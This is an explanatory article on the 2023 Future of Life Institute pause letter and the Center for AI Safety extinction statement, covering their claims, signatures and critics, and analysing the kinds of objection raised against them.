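# The 2023 AI pause letter, the extinction-risk statement and the replies to them

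## What were the two 2023 texts, and who objected?

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations in the United States published short public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and gathered signatures for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, soon known as the "pause letter", which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence of 22 words, which urged the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence has several names, of which "extinction statement" is the most convenient. Well-known scientists signed both texts. Other researchers, campaigners and professional bodies replied that the texts were hype, a sales pitch, a distraction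 or unworkable.

### From GPT-4 to the summer of 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after releasing the chatbot ChatGPT. The company described a model that accepts images as well as text and reaches human level on various professional and academic tests, but is less capable than people in many real situations (quoted in Willison, 2023). GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code.

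Developers produce such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. FLI proposed pausing work at this stage. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that companies could go on selling and using the systems they already had. It adds that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

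GPT-4 came out in the same week as AI products from Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, and OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, according to VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers*. That Friday, four researchers held an online event to mark two years since their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper calls language models "stochastic parrots" because, in its account, they stitch words together by probability without any reference to meaning. It advised developers to weigh environmental and financial costs first and to document their data carefully, and it encouraged research in directions other than ever larger models.

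The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but FLI first circulated it under a press embargo, and most readers first saw it on 28 or 29 March. FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Each text's organiser is therefore worth distinguishing from its signatories, who may not share all of the organiser's beliefs. FLI acknowledged that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter.

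FLI's letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in its first footnote as evidence of profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* mainly argues that the harms of AI are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

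In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that month to speak more freely about potential harms. CAIS published the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

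All three chief executives who had been to the White House signed the extinction statement. None of them had signed the pause letter, and few others at the leading laboratories had, though three research scientists at DeepMind did. Altman had criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) contrasted that criticism with the brevity of the one-sentence statement he signed. Bengio and Russell signed both texts.

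Several counter-statements followed over the summer. BCS, the British professional body for computing, had already called a pause unrealistic. In July it published an open letter disputing the portrayal of AI as a threat to humanity, and Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 19 July.

### The organisations, and a common error about DAIR

FLI was founded in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its other founders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI describes its work as steering powerful technologies towards benefit and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* originally called it the primary donor, which Reuters later corrected.

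CAIS is younger and narrower in scope. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, founded it with Oliver Zhang in San Francisco in 2022 to reduce what they call societal-scale risks from AI. It does research and advocacy, and supports newcomers to the field.

Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within, but the company abruptly and very publicly dismissed her, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*. She then founded DAIR, a non-profit that exposes harms from AI and supports research into technology that benefits the communities it affects.

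The reply to the pause letter appeared on DAIR's site, but only one of its four authors, Gebru, belonged to DAIR. Emily Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student there, and Margaret Mitchell was chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Google had dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, but the other two were not its employees. Many readers took the reply for the work of DAIR's staff because of where it appeared, and a TechCrunch article, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, wrongly said that all four worked together at the institute and that Google had pushed them out. Their affiliations have some bearing on later arguments about motive, because the objection came from people with three different employers and was not the position of one institute.

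### Two research communities

The quarrel drew on two bodies of research. Researchers in one of them study present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, exploited labour, false information and surveillance. Mitchell, for example, told the US Senate that she joined Google in 2016 and investigated skews in the data from which AI systems learn (Mitchell, 2024). She found that collecting more data tended to reproduce the same skews rather than correct them. With the support of Google executives, she started a team called Ethical AI and hired Gebru to lead it with her. *Stochastic Parrots* raised a similar concern about language models. It argued that much of the text used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, came from internet forums that left out women, older people and marginalised groups, and that systems built on the model would inherit the bias.

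The other community, usually called AI safety, studies the loss of control over future systems. Its central worry is that developers will build machines more capable than people and then find that they cannot predict, correct or stop them. Its members often speak of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have lost all say over what happens to them.

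The term longtermism causes more confusion. It refers to the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Many people who work on existential risk hold this view, but worrying about extinction does not depend on it, since extinction within the next few decades would kill people alive now. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors called FLI "a longtermist organization" in a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted on the day of their reply, and they associated it with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* went further and described longtermists as believing that humanity must do "whatever is necessary" to reach a technological utopia. That description is hostile, and a person can accept the definition above without fitting it.

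Some people belong to both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. FLI cited the paper, and she told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to have this effect. Prominent signatories of the pause letter included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne whose field includes the ethics of technology. Marian Rogers Croak, a Google vice-president responsible for its centre for responsible AI, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Job titles are weak evidence of what a person worries about most, but these are enough to show that ethicists and safety researchers were not neatly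 divided.

### How many people signed, and which signatures were real

Published signature counts for the pause letter differ widely, mostly because journalists and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted on different days. Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later Reuters reported more than 1,800. The PDF that FLI produced on 5 May lists 27,565. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024) put the total above 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*. In 2026 the counter on FLI's page for the letter showed 31,810.

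In its FAQ, dated 31 March, FLI claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors as signatories, together far more than the Reuters total for that day. The likely reasons for the difference are that FLI had stopped adding names to the public list while it checked them, and that it kept revising the FAQ after first publishing it.

FLI had good reason to check signatures, because several were fake. Brandon Gorrell of the online outlet Pirate Wires reported that Altman and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates had appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder, confirmed that both signatures were fake and told Gorrell that FLI had removed them and tightened its procedure. After the letter went public, Altman's name appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Pranksters also added the names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping,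 and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, who had to explain that he did not support the letter. FLI said that someone had shared the text on social media too early and that people had maliciously added names before it was ready. It also said it had directly and independently verified the signatures near the top of the list.

The Center for AI Safety avoided false signatures by confirming each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The extinction statement had more than 350 signatories at its launch. Altman and Gates, whose names had been falsely added to the pause letter, are both on its published list. The Future of Life Institute now checks every name on its open letters with email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review.

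The false names embarrassed FLI and make the pause letter's total a poor measure of expert opinion, but they do not put the prominent signatures in doubt. A Reuters reporter separately confirmed Musk's, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio's. Anyone could submit a name to the pause letter through a web form, whereas CAIS began with selected experts and expanded from there. The gap between 350 and 30,000 therefore reflects how the signatures were collected and cannot show which text had more support among experts.

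### The charges

Critics made five main charges against the two texts, three of them by 29 March. The first was exaggeration. Kahn reported Bender's complaint that the letter fed the hype around AI while claiming to point out its dangers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed. He also made the second charge, that the letter served the industry's interests, because he suspected it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Others thought that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor, which Tegmark called "quite hilarious", adding that Musk had no role in the drafting. The third charge was that a pause was unworkable. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, saw no realistic way to carry out a moratorium unless governments enforced it. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

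The extinction statement contained no plan, so objectors criticised the priority CAIS had chosen. The sceptics whom Roose described thought AI was too immature to pose an existential threat and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Bender responded on 30 May that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to draw attention away from their own practices, such as data theft and wasteful use of energy (quoted in Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). This charge does not depend on whether extinction is a serious risk, because public warnings about a real risk could still take money or political attention away from people whom AI systems harm today.

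## What exactly did each text claim, and how can an objection miss it?

Whether the charges of hype, self-interest and distraction succeed depends partly on what FLI and CAIS wrote. The pause letter combines factual claims, value judgements, a request and a list of policies, so a critic can reject one part and accept the rest. The extinction statement contains only one value judgement and the assumptions behind it.

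### Why FLI thought AI was dangerous

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opens its letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The word "can" makes this a weak claim, since it would be true even if most such systems did no harm. FLI gives no probability or date. "Human-competitive" is also a looser term than "human-level", because a program might rival people at writing essays and still be unable to run a small office.

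A footnote cites twelve books and papers in support, which deal with different dangers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, covers problems such as discrimination and misinformation. *GPTs are GPTs* is about effects on jobs. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* are about losing control of machines more capable than people. The list shows that researchers had identified several serious risks, but not that they agreed on which mattered most. It also includes *Stochastic Parrots*, although its authors disowned the letter.

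The list also includes *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which treats existing AI as a possible existential risk factor. Such a factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example, since it could push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons. The paper describes how AI might have a similar effect by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information that people rely on. It presents this as a hypothesis with plausible causal routes and does not measure how much risk each route adds, so it supports a claim about what AI "can" do, but not about what it probably will do.

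FLI also states that leading laboratories acknowledge the risks, and cites two interviews that support this. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), Altman worried about large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses in less than ten years. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told TIME that AI was on the verge of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and urged his competitors to be more careful. But Altman also told ABC News that he did not share the fear of AI that makes its own decisions and plots to dominate the world. He called the technology "a tool that is very much in human control", which contradicts what FLI goes on to claim about control.

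In the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) next quotes one of the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list it had coordinated itself. The principle states that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and calls for planning with matching care. FLI left out the next principle, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". This choice fits a letter about several kinds of harm better than it fits a disguised warning of extinction, although FLI may simply have wanted wording that more people would sign.

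The letter's boldest factual claim has no footnote. FLI states that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader asked for evidence of the race. Many members of that forum take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. The sources FLI cited elsewhere contain some evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "the competitive landscape" as one reason for withholding the model's size and training method. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether to publish a more efficient training method that less careful companies might use. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because others already knew about it. These examples show competitive pressure, but "out-of-control" is FLI's own judgement.

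Read literally, the claim that nobody can predict these systems is false. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the amount of computation used in training, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The constants a and b describe how the loss falls as computation grows, and c is the loss that remains however much computation is used. The smaller models used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". On one task where larger models had previously done worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI's report therefore supports the defensible version of FLI's claim,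 which is that developers cannot predict every ability that matters before they train a model.

FLI's last factual claim about existing technology is that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". FLI cites the same OpenAI report and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers who experimented with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. But GPT-4 ranked below 95 per cent of competitors in Codeforces programming contests and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on another programming site. By writing "becoming", FLI claims a trend rather than equality with people, so a list of GPT-4's failures would not refute the claim unless it also cast doubt on that trend.

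### What the four questions imply

The letter then asks about four choices that FLI thinks society faces: whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and falsehoods, "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", create "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of our civilisation.

FLI's four questions suggest views without asserting them, so a critic cannot show that the questions are false. FLI plainly expects the answer no to each, and asking whether we should do something normally suggests that we could. If a council asks residents whether it should close the library, they have reason to think it could. FLI also refers to the questions as "such decisions", which treats them as real choices. A reasonable reader will therefore infer that FLI thought AI might one day be able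 to replace all human work.

FLI gives no date for the automation of jobs and says only that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace us, so the reader has no ground for inferring that GPT-4 or its immediate successor could do either. The propaganda question is more immediate, because language models could already produce false text in bulk. A critic who objects that the systems of 2023 could not take over every job has a point against some of that year's excitement about AI, but FLI did not claim or clearly imply that they could.

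A stronger criticism of the questions came from a reader in *FLI open letter*, who thought that such different concerns "water down" the problem and that most of them are about how people use AI rather than how developers build it. This is right about propaganda, because a pause in training would leave GPT-4 on the market and anyone could still use it to write propaganda. The pause is much more clearly connected to minds that might outsmart us, since developers would have to train those first.

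FLI answers its questions by saying that society must not delegate such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It also says that developers should build powerful systems only when there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and it requires more confidence for systems with greater potential effects. These are value judgements, and they put the burden of proof on developers. Someone might accept every factual claim in the letter and still think that AI's likely benefits justify going ahead under uncertainty.

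### What FLI asked for

FLI introduces its request by quoting a sentence from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase computation. FLI replies, "We agree. That point is now."

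This agreement is only partial. OpenAI spoke of slower growth in computation, while FLI wanted to pause the training of more powerful systems. In the same essay, OpenAI argued for releasing successively stronger models so that society could adjust gradually, and it did not think that stopping AGI development forever was possible or desirable. But it also thought that coordination between developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, and it promised to act as if the risks were existential. FLI could fairly cite OpenAI for the principle that developers might need to slow down together, but it was FLI's own judgement that the time had come to do so.

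FLI called for a pause of at least six months that would begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". A voluntary pause by one company would not meet these conditions. If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The letter asks laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write and implement shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. FLI wants the protocols to ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, it claims "ample legal precedent" for this standard, but its one example is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are not binding law. They require that AI systems do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is an easier standard to meet, since a car can pose no unreasonable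 risk without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The example therefore shows only that governments had accepted a less strict safety requirement for AI than FLI's.

FLI asks developers to work with policymakers on governance "in parallel", and it lists seven measures as a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large stores of computing power
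- ways to mark and trace AI-generated material and to track leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for research on technical AI safety
- well-resourced institutions to deal with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not expect anyone to create regulators or pass liability laws within the six months. The letter called for that work "in parallel" with the pause, and FLI wrote in its FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

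FLI ends the letter by looking forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of existing systems and have time to adapt. It argues that society has paused other dangerous technologies before, and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which alters an organism, often a virus, to give it new abilities. FLI cites no source for these examples and does not explain how any of the restrictions worked, so the footnote supports only the general point that societies sometimes choose not to do things they could do.

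### What the letter leaves out

The word "extinction" does not appear in the pause letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in its first footnote. In the main text, FLI comes closest to mentioning extinction when it asks about minds that might "replace us", which many readers will reasonably take to include extinction. A critic may therefore object that the letter suggests extinction, but should not quote FLI as predicting it.

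FLI also writes that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and it wants research to continue on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent. The objection that society cannot or should not halt all AI research therefore doesn't address FLI's proposal.

Critics have a stronger case about other omissions. The FLI letter does not discuss bias, exploited labour or energy use. It lists eight qualities that research should improve, including accuracy, robustness and trustworthiness, but not fairness. The objection that it ignores present harms altogether would be wrong, since it mentions propaganda, jobs and liability for damage. But it mostly leaves out the harms that the *Stochastic Parrots* authors had spent years studying.

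In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named discrimination, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour and environmental damage among the harms of AI, called them "deeply concerning", and listed regulation it had supported to reduce them. The FAQ is good evidence of what the organisers believed, but it does not change the letter that people had already signed, and FLI warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Anyone claiming that FLI did not care about discrimination would need to deal with the FAQ, but it is still true that the letter does not mention discrimination.

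In April, Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. According to The Decoder (2023), he added that OpenAI would not begin "for some time". The published letter makes no claim about GPT-5, so if Altman's account of the draft is right, he was objecting to a mistake that FLI had removed before publication. He also complained that the letter left out safety problems with what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. That complaint applies to the published text, since the pause would have allowed such work to continue.

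### One sentence from CAIS

The extinction statement is a single sentence that makes far fewer claims than the pause letter, so most objections to it concern what it suggests, who signed it or what it might cause. Dan Hendrycks told Fortune that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policies. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that CAIS had not explained what the risks were, how severe it considered them, or who should reduce them and how.

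The Center for AI Safety begins the sentence with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which takes for granted that there is such a risk. Philosophers call such an assumption a presupposition, and one way to recognise it is that it remains when the sentence is negated. Someone who says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority still seems to accept that the risk exists. A critic who thinks the risk is zero has to reject the presupposition, not just call for other priorities.

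For the statement to be true, the risk must also be large enough to deserve effort, and people must be able to reduce it. CAIS gives no figure for either. Because extinction would be so great a loss, someone could accept the statement and still think the probability quite low. The statement does not specify a period or limit "AI" to language models such as GPT-4. Evidence that GPT-4 could not cause human extinction would therefore not count against it unless the evidence also applied to future systems.

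CAIS asserts that reducing the risk should be "a global priority". The word "a" allows for other priorities, and so does the rest of the sentence, which places the task "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "Such as" introduces examples, so the sentence does not exclude climate change or other dangers from AI. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners, signed the statement, which would be odd if he had understood it to rank AI above climate change.

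"Alongside" is harder to interpret. A health minister who calls for action on drowning alongside heart disease does not claim that the two kill equally many people, and the sentence likewise does not state that AI is as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe. But CAIS could have chosen milder comparisons, and naming pandemics and nuclear war suggests that AI belongs among the few dangers that governments treat most seriously. A critic may fairly dispute that suggestion, and a defender who insists that "alongside" merely means "as well as" gives the sentence a weaker meaning than almost any reader would.

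### The preamble and the press release

In a short preamble above its one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) refers to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. With common knowledge, people share a belief and each knows that the others hold it, which makes it safer to speak.

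The preamble to the extinction-risk statement is relevant to two objections. In it, CAIS calls other risks from AI important and urgent, so it did not present extinction as the only one worth attention. The preamble also shows that, besides making an argument, the statement was meant to reveal how many experts held a view. The list of signatories does this even though the sentence they signed offers no reasons.

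The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was less restrained in its press release than in the statement itself. The headline announced that top AI scientists warned of a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories asked for AI to be a priority together with nuclear war, whereas the headline compares the sizes of the dangers. "On scale" might refer to the number of deaths, in which case extinction would be worse than most nuclear wars, or to the overall risk, which would also depend on how likely each disaster is. CAIS gives no estimate that would let a reader check the second comparison.

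In the press release, Hendrycks also went further than the signed text, saying that the dangers of future AI needed "the same level of effort" as nuclear war. CAIS described its coalition as "establishing" that extinction from AI is one of the world's most important problems. A long list of experts can show that many of them believe this, but it cannot by itself show that they are right. The same press release does mention harms people already feel and calls it crucial to address them.

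News outlets compared the sizes of the risks even more directly. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* attributed the claim in its headline to industry leaders, who had signed the milder sentence. A reader who objected that AI was nowhere near as dangerous as nuclear weapons was answering a claim that CAIS had helped to spread. That objection is fair against CAIS, but it does not refute the sentence that Hinton, Bengio and the others signed.

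### Five kinds of objection

An **objection to the text** denies a claim that the text makes or depends on. For example, one commenter in *FLI open letter* argued that a pause would take six months off OpenAI's lead and let other companies catch up, which might make the race more dangerous. FLI's request makes sense only if a pause would reduce the danger, so this argument, if correct, would defeat it.

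Before making such an objection, a critic has to decide what the text means. Philosophers recommend the principle of charity, which Neil Wilson named in 1959 and W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later made central to their theories of interpretation. In ordinary argument, it means responding to the most reasonable reading when a text allows several. A charitable reader would take FLI to mean that developers cannot predict every important ability of a new model, because the literal claim that they can predict nothing is easy to refute. But the principle does not allow a defender to add content that is missing, such as a discussion of exploited labour in the pause letter.

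Critics who interpret a text unfairly may attack a straw man. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguish misrepresenting an opponent's position from choosing a weak opponent and treating that person's defeat as everyone's. Refuting the most extreme signatory of the pause letter would be the second kind of mistake. Aikin and John Casey also describe the "hollow man", an attack on a position that no real opponent holds. An **objection to something not said** denies a claim that the text neither states nor implies. For example, "we cannot halt all AI research" is such an objection when directed at the pause letter, even if other campaigners did want that.

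An **objection to an implication** denies something that the text does not state but a reasonable reader would infer from it. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* argues that people make such inferences because they assume a speaker is cooperating, that is, giving enough information, trying to be truthful, staying relevant and being clear. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is not much good at philosophy, because a cooperative teacher would have mentioned any talent for it. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

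A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not a statement, without contradiction. The teacher, for example, could add that the student is also a superb philosopher. The same test applies to what FLI and CAIS implied by leaving out bias and discrimination. FLI wrote broadly about "profound risks to society", so readers could reasonably infer from its silence that it thought these harms less pressing. It cancelled any suggestion that it did not care about them in its FAQ, but only after the letter had appeared. CAIS addressed only one risk, in one sentence, and had already acknowledged others in its preamble.

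Critics can fairly object to what a text implies. A reader in *FLI open letter* rejected what they called the "clear implication" that the trouble with technology leaders is that nobody elected them, and thought competence mattered more than election. FLI never wrote that elected politicians have better judgement. But it chose the word "unelected", which would have no purpose unless election mattered, so the reader was objecting to something FLI conveyed.

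An **objection to the speaker** concerns the motives, interests or ideology of organisers or signatories. David Meyer of Fortune suspected that the extinction statement attracted AI executives because it made their technology seem powerful without committing them to any action. Even if he was right about every executive who signed, the risk of extinction would be the same size and reducing it would be just as important.

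The signers' motives still affect how much a reader should trust their signatures. The CAIS statement is a single sentence with no argument, so a reader who is persuaded by it is mostly relying on the people who signed. If some of them had a financial reason to sign, their signatures are weaker evidence, but those of academics without such a reason are unaffected. The pause letter depends less on trust because it cites sources that a reader can check.

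An **objection to the effects** is about what publishing the text will cause, whether or not the text is true. For example, a hospital that truthfully announces a drug shortage may cause patients to hoard the drug. Meyer also worried that the statement would feed a moral panic and that moral panics lead to poor policy. This worry doesn't bear on whether AI could cause extinction, so evidence that it could would not answer him. The warning that a pause would help OpenAI's rivals is a different kind of objection, because it predicts what would follow from carrying out FLI's request, and FLI's case for a pause depends on that prediction being wrong.

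The word "hype" can refer to several of these objections. Someone who applies it to the pause letter may mean that AI is less capable than FLI claims, which is an objection to the text. They may mean that FLI or its signatories stood to gain from exaggeration, or that readers will come away believing the industry's advertising. Each objection needs its own evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

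Defenders can also avoid an objection, by advancing a bold claim and then, under criticism, defending only a modest one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this to a medieval castle, where people live in a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and retreat to a strong tower, the motte, when enemies come. Someone would be making this kind of retreat if they publicised a danger "on Scale with Nuclear War" and then replied to critics that the statement merely asks for AI to be one priority among several.

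### Did FLI think six months was enough?

The discussion in *FLI open letter* includes a clear example of an objection that missed the text, from a sympathetic reader. This reader thought a six-month pause would be "pretty good if attained" and would have signed a narrower letter, but did not believe that any audits or protocols could prove future AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

To explain the worry, the reader imagined the laboratories pausing and then announcing protocols that they said met FLI's standard. If a signatory protested that no such protocols existed, the laboratories could ask why they had signed a letter saying that people could find them within six months. The signatory would look dishonest, and others would have less reason to trust them.

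Another commenter pointed out that FLI had asked for a pause of "at least 6 months, not exactly 6 months". The letter allows for an indefinite pause, so someone who doubted that suitable protocols existed could still sign it. The first reader agreed and admitted to having misread the letter.

Grice's account explains why the mistake is easy to make. When someone asks for six months, listeners usually assume that six months will do, since a cooperative speaker who needed more would ask for more. The words "at least" cancel that implicature, but many summaries left them out. Fortune described a "six-month moratorium" and Reuters a "six-month circuit-breaker". The Future of Life Institute also omitted them in its own FAQ, writing that it was calling for a pause "for 6 months". Readers who knew the proposal from the press or the FAQ had little chance of noticing the difference.

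The correction did not answer the whole objection. FLI still wanted protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and the letter gives no other condition for ending the pause if nobody can ever write them. After thinking about it overnight, the reader still refused to sign, mainly for reasons unrelated to the misreading. They expected government involvement to be indiscriminate and corrupt, and thought it better to be able to argue with the people who currently make the decisions.

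The words "at least" also create a difficulty for the Future of Life Institute. It answered the worry that other countries would overtake the leading laboratories by saying that a six-month pause is "not long enough" for them to catch up. That reply works only if the pause ends after about six months. A defender cannot both answer doubts about the safety protocols by allowing the pause to continue for years and reassure people about foreign competitors by promising that it will be short.

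## Did the researchers who disowned the pause letter answer what it said?

Emily Bender replied to the pause letter twice. She went through it almost paragraph by paragraph in a Twitter thread soon after it appeared, and on 31 March she and her three co-authors on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper published a joint statement on DAIR's website. In both, she accused the Future of Life Institute (FLI) of hype and supported some of what it wanted governments to do.

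### Bender's thread

Bender introduced FLI as a longtermist operation and then took the letter's claims in order. She accepted that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race but, in a passage that Popular Science quoted, denied that anyone had developed a "digital mind" or was developing one. FLI had written that not even the creators of these systems can understand or reliably control them. Bender answered that OpenAI could control ChatGPT simply by not offering it to the public as a source of information. She conceded that researchers had open questions about how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, but thought they could study these questions better if companies disclosed their training data, model designs and training methods.

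Bender's answer about control does not quite address FLI's claim. She was writing about whether developers have to release a system, while FLI was presumably writing about whether they can determine what it does when people use it. Her answer is also an odd reason to reject the letter, because FLI was asking companies to exercise the same kind of control one step earlier, by not yet training the next model.

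She was glad that FLI had asked about propaganda, but called the other three questions "unhinged" and thought they helped companies sell their products. This is the charge of criti-hype, criticism that spreads a seller's exaggerations. She was milder about the pause. She compared it to a truce between laboratories and wondered whether people who believed they were building AI might consider it in that form. She never argued that they should keep training larger models.

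Bender also supported several of FLI's policies, with changes. She wanted regulation to require watermarks and records of where material came from. She agreed with liability, as long as it fell on people and corporations, and with public funding, though she would have put research on the social effects of these systems ahead of technical AI safety. She ended with a list of people for policymakers to read instead of worried technology executives, including the journalist Billy Perrigo, whose TIME interview with Demis Hassabis FLI had cited.

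### The joint statement

The joint statement's title refers to "listed" authors because seven people worked on *Stochastic Parrots* and some had to remove their names at their employer's insistence. Margaret Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym that FLI copied into its footnote.

Gebru and colleagues began by agreeing with a number of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in the words that Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted, and drew attention to imagined machines. They described such hypothetical risks as the focus of longtermism, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They also complained that FLI had addressed none of the harms then under way, and listed three,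 which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced:

- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information
- the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality

They proposed regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. They agreed with FLI that unelected technology leaders should not make the important decisions, but they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make those decisions either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including migrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies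 take, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems.

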